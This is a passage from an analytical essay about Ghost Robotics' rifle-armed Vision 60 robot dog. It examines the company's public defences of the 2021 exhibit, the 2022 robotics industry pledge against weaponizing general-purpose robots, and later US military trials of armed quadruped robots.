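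The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. It would explain why so many people talked about machines taking over when they were looking at a remote-controlled rifle. The association has lasted, and Human Rights Watch's *Bringing Dystopian Dogs to Heel* (2025) uses robot dogs and "Metalhead" to introduce weapons without meaningful human control. But Baron offers no evidence that a dog shape makes anyone feel more responsible for a shooting. Pet owners feel responsible because they live with the animal and are in charge of it, which isn't true of people who see a photograph of the robot. The soldiers who work with it might grow fond of it instead, which seems to be what SWORD wanted from its "best friend" slogan.

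Parikh and Baron agree that the same rifle on wheels would have caused less fuss. Parikh took this as a sign that people were overreacting to his robot, but it could equally mean that they were paying too little attention to the armed vehicles parked around it.

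## How did Ghost Robotics defend the exhibit, and how have its arguments fared?

In 2020, the year before the show, Parikh told Digital Trends that killer robots were not part of Ghost's plans. "We've not heard once where [governments] want to use this for weapons," he said in *Meet Ghost Robotics, the Boston Dynamics of combat bots*. He said customers wanted the robots for jobs such as bomb disposal, checking perimeters and identifying threats.

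By October 2021, Parikh was telling New Scientist that customers had picked the robot for its ability to reach a good firing position. Both statements could be true if customers began asking about guns in the meantime, and Parikh had never promised to refuse such requests. But the interest was easy to foresee. Ghost's first contract came from the Naval Special Warfare Command, which runs the Navy SEALs, according to 34th Street Magazine's *In the GRASP of Death*, a 2026 article on robotics research at the University of Pennsylvania. The Digital Trends article also describes Hermes, a 20 kg robot that went to Afghanistan in 2002 and could carry a grenade launcher and a shotgun.

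Once Ghost had exhibited a robot with a rifle, it could no longer defend itself by citing a lack of demand for armed robots. Parikh replied that a person controlled the gun and that critics had singled out his robot, but neither reply settled whether Ghost should have helped to arm it. The company made other arguments for doing so.

### The robot and the payload

Ghost told the technology site TechCrunch in October 2021 that it does not make the payloads and is "not going to dictate to our government customers how they use the robots". Seitz quotes the interview in an article for the Daily Dot, *Boston Dynamics, which makes a robot dog you can put a gun on*.

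The part about payloads is literally true. SWORD made the rifle, and its press release says soldiers can quickly attach it to many kinds of platform and remove it. A customer could buy a Vision 60 without buying a SPUR. On this view, Ghost is like a truck maker whose vehicles an army later fits with machine guns.

However, Ghost had advertised this gun in a tweet and listed "lethality" among the robot's uses on its own stand. SWORD Defense called the exhibited version "a product of a partnership" between the two companies. The payload argument therefore rebuts the claim that Ghost built a rifle, but not the claim that it helped market one.

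Daniel Koditschek, the Pennsylvania professor who had supervised both founders' doctorates, made the second accusation in an open letter to Parikh in November 2021. Action Network's *Petition to Shut Down Ghost Robotics*, part of a later campaign against the company, quotes his objection to its "active partnership toward the creation of an armed quadruped". He wrote that putting guns on small, agile legged machines "transgresses a crucial ethical barrier". According to 34th Street Magazine, he also demanded that Ghost remove all references to his laboratory from its website and advertising.

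In the passage that the petition quotes, Koditschek uses the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" for hundreds of armed robots operating as an autonomously coordinated swarm. The magazine overstates this by saying that he applied the phrase to Ghost's robots. Ghost had exhibited one robot with a remote-controlled rifle.

By 2026 Koditschek had softened, telling the magazine that he was "quite comfortable with the Ghost Robotics position" and that Ghost could no more direct what military laboratories did with its machines than car companies could direct what buyers did with their cars. He has an interest in the matter, since he estimates that the Defense Department has provided about 85% of his research funding over his career. But the department was already funding him when he wrote the angry letter, so the money doesn't explain why he changed his mind. More importantly, the car comparison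 concerns what customers do after a sale, while his 2021 complaint was about what Ghost did with SWORD before any sale.

A manufacturer can also set conditions on use. Seitz quotes Boston Dynamics' rule that it will not sell to or work with anyone who wants to use its robots as weapons. Enforcing such a rule is harder. According to Boston Dynamics, the art collective that put a paintball gun on Spot had misled the company about its plans. A ban in Ghost's contracts might not have kept every Vision 60 unarmed, but Ghost wasn't trying to do that. The petition quotes Parikh as saying in 2021 that if customers needed to put a weapon on the robot to do their job, "we are happy for them to do that". The petition gives no location for the remark. If accurate, the quotation is a franker defence than the argument about payloads.

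Ghost later went further in its own advertising. Poulson describes a video that Ghost published about four months after a South Korean arms maker announced that it was buying the company, so in roughly the spring of 2024. In the video, a Vision 60 quickly kills two armed fighters using a SIG Sauer rifle on a motorized mount from the Colorado firm AimLock, a laser rangefinder, and an Nvidia computer. Other companies made all of this equipment, so Ghost could still say that it does not make payloads. But advertising the use of its robot to kill people is hard to reconcile with leaving that choice entirely to customers.

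### Allied buyers and safer soldiers

Ghost also told TechCrunch that it sold only to the US and allied governments. It said it received many inquiries from Russia and China but did not ship there. Kenneally, who took over after Parikh died in March 2022, repeated the policy that May in an interview with The Washington Times (2022). The newspaper also paraphrased him as saying that there were no approval issues or restrictions on shipping the robots anywhere. If that paraphrase is accurate, Ghost chose the limit itself and could change it.

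The policy gives some protection against hostile armies getting the robot from Ghost, but it doesn't address objections to how allied armies use it. Israel became the main example. The Robot Report printed a company statement that lists Israel among Ghost's allied government customers, along with Britain, Australia, Germany, Singapore and South Korea. According to Poulson, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in early 2024 that Israel's armed forces had bought at least four Vision 60s. They used the robots in Gaza with a small drone called the Rooster, according to the petition. Local protests followed, and in January 2025 Ghost left its premises at the university's Pennovation Center.

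It is much less certain whether any of those robots carried rifles in Gaza. 34th Street Magazine says that Vision 60s "prowl the Gaza Strip" and that a 2023 Israeli television segment shows them firing assault rifles. Neither the petition nor Poulson's article mentions rifle fire there, though both are highly critical of Ghost and would have had good reason to include it. A clip of a robot firing also would not establish that soldiers used it that way in combat.

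Ghost's most consistent argument has been that robots keep soldiers out of danger. Parikh made this argument in 2020 while denying that customers wanted weapons. Kenneally used it to defend weapons in 2026, writing to 34th Street Magazine that Ghost's support for its government customers "may mean weaponized payloads on the robots" to protect service members.

The argument is strongest for jobs like bomb disposal, where a robot can take the blast instead of a person. An armed robot can also protect soldiers on its own side, and Popular Science suggested in 2021 that one could draw enemy fire while soldiers moved to better positions. But people in its line of fire, who may include bystanders, are in more danger. Kenneally told The Washington Times that Ghost wanted "all humans further from harm's way". That makes sense for reconnaissance, inspection and security, the uses he was discussing,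 but it cannot describe a sniper rifle.

Ghost has sometimes described the robot without mentioning weapons. Kenneally told the House subcommittee in June 2023 that Vision 60s with the right sensors could help detect fentanyl at the border and find migrants at risk of drowning or heatstroke. He had no obligation to list every use, but his written testimony does not mention weapons, so a member of Congress who relied on it would not have learned that anyone had armed the robot.

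### Companies or governments?

Ghost Robotics argues on its website, in *Robots in the Real World*, that policy on armed robots "should be determined by the elected government and not by individual companies". It cites Directive 3000.09 and the State Department's control over which customers and countries can have advanced American technology as examples of existing rules. The statement dates from 2024 or later, since it mentions an earthquake of that year. Ghost contrasts its position with an open letter that six other robotics organizations published in October 2022.

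Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Unitree and Open Robotics signed the letter, which Open Robotics announced in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022). In the letter, Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, they promise not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support others in doing so. They also promise to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that would make misuse harder. They say they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

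Seitz thought the letter seemed to call out Ghost. The signatories, though, say they were worried by a small number of people who had publicized "makeshift efforts" to arm commercially available robots in recent months. That sounds more like the work of hobbyists than a product shown at a trade show a year earlier. Air Force Times' *Robotics companies don't want robots weaponized. Will anyone listen?* (2022) describes one likely example, a July 2022 video of a gun-firing Unitree robot, reportedly the work of a Russian hoverbike maker.

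Ghost says it applauds the spirit of the letter but complains, fairly, that the signatories never define "general purpose". Brendan Schulman, a Boston Dynamics executive, later said they meant robots that are "more affordable, adaptable, accessible, and easy to operate", according to The American Genius. This helps a little but does not settle whether a robot like the Vision 60 counts. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, found the pledge narrow because the signatories had not ruled out working with armed forces, Fortune (2022) reported.

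Ghost misquotes the letter as saying that general-purpose legged robots "should never be weaponized", a sentence that does not appear in the text. The signatories made a promise about their own products and urged others to make similar promises. The American Genius wrongly concluded that the signatories would accept their robots being armed by police and soldiers. The promise has no exception for government customers, and the letter's passage about defence concerns technologies that governments already use.

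Ghost's best evidence against relying on companies' promises not to arm robots is a set of videos showing the Chinese army testing armed versions of Unitree's robots. 34th Street Magazine says that Unitree is collaborating with the army, but gives no evidence of the company's role. An army can buy a robot and mount the gun itself, so Unitree may have kept its promise but been unable to stop a customer from arming its robots. Companies can also drop their policies. Exyn Technologies, which like Ghost has roots at the University of Pennsylvania, used to state on its website that it did not support arming its autonomous systems. By 29 March 2026 the page was gone and Exyn had set up a defence subsidiary, although an executive told the magazine that its policy was effectively unchanged.

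All this is a good reason to want laws in addition to companies' promises, but not to abandon the promises. The signatories had themselves asked policymakers to prohibit misuse. They differ from Ghost mainly about what a company should do when the law allows it to arm a robot. Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon and doesn't cover that decision. Boston Dynamics and Ghost both operate under American law and made opposite choices.

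Leaving the decision to government also assumes that officials will examine the risks properly. 34th Street Magazine reports that the Trump administration has cut the staff of the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm by almost 90%. Officials also hear from companies when they make these decisions. Ghost hired Washington lobbyists in April 2022, and Kenneally said this was to help get the word out about its product. The company now offers to help shape policy on the ethics of robots.

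### SWORD's explanation

In *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing* (Carpenter, 2023), SWORD's president, Jeremy Elrod, gave a different reason for the exhibit. He told Carpenter that his company had wanted to "push the envelope a little bit" and show people the future. "The conversation needs to start being had here in the U.S.," he said.

SWORD's October 2021 press release, however, described the rifle as a product, listed military uses such as being first into a building, and gave an email address for inquiries. Campaigners had also been trying for years to get autonomous weapons banned, so the conversation was already under way. Elrod may sincerely have wanted more discussion, but the exhibit looks mainly like an attempt to interest buyers.

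He said that the armed robot was for sale only to military clients and was "many, many years" away from police use, if it ever got there. But he also said that when police agencies approach him about armed robots, he tells them they need extensive training and detailed policies on the use of force. So the people on Twitter who feared police use were right that some police forces were interested. Carpenter reports that critics also worry about the programme that passes surplus military equipment to local police. A Pentagon spokeswoman told him that all robots have their weapons removed before they reach the police, but a robot built to take different payloads could carry another rifle.

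### Which guns came later?

By July 2023, less than two years after the show, the US Army had experimented with its M4A1 carbine on the Vision 60 and was considering the newer XM7 rifle, according to Roaten. The official she interviewed hoped the robots would become cheap enough for units to risk losing them in battle.

Marine special forces had two armed Vision 60s by May 2024. In *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators*, Altman and Parken (2024) identify the weapon as SENTRY, a remotely operated gun system from Onyx Industries. One of the two guns fired 6.5 Creedmoor, so it could easily be mistaken for the SPUR. An Onyx manager said that SENTRY could detect people, vehicles and drones, lock on to them, and alert an operator, who would decide whether to fire. The War Zone had imagined similar capabilities for a future SPUR in 2021. Parikh's statement that there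 was "no autonomy or AI" would not be true of SENTRY as Onyx describes it, though it may have been true of SWORD's rifle. The Marine command replied that it was evaluating the robot and "not fielding this capability at this time", and that Onyx's comments might reflect the firm's own products more than the command's plans.

The M16-type rifle that the Army's 10th Mountain Division tried in August 2024 was meant for shooting down drones. *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones Being Tested* (Trevithick, 2024) describes it as sitting on a small turret with a large sight marked "Lone Wolf", and says that soldiers appeared to control the gun from tablets. Apparently the same turret went to Saudi Arabia that September and fired at several stationary targets on the ground, according to *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024).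 *US special forces testing lethal Q-UGVs* (White) reports that US Special Operations Command has also considered a grenade launcher and a shotgun from Skyborne Technologies for four-legged robots.

These trials support Ghost's description of the Vision 60 as a platform, because customers have put several firms' guns on it. They also largely undermine Parikh's 2020 statement that governments were not asking for weapons. But an Army spokesman said that such demonstrations do not necessarily lead to formal programmes. Kenneally told Janes in December 2025 that the US military still had no requirement for four-legged robots, armed or unarmed. A requirement is an official statement of need, and large purchases normally depend on one.

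It is unclear what became of the SPUR. None of these reports names it as the weapon used in a trial or identifies a buyer. In February 2023, Elrod still described the armed robot as for sale. In May 2024, Altman and Parken mentioned the SPUR only as background when discussing another company's gun.
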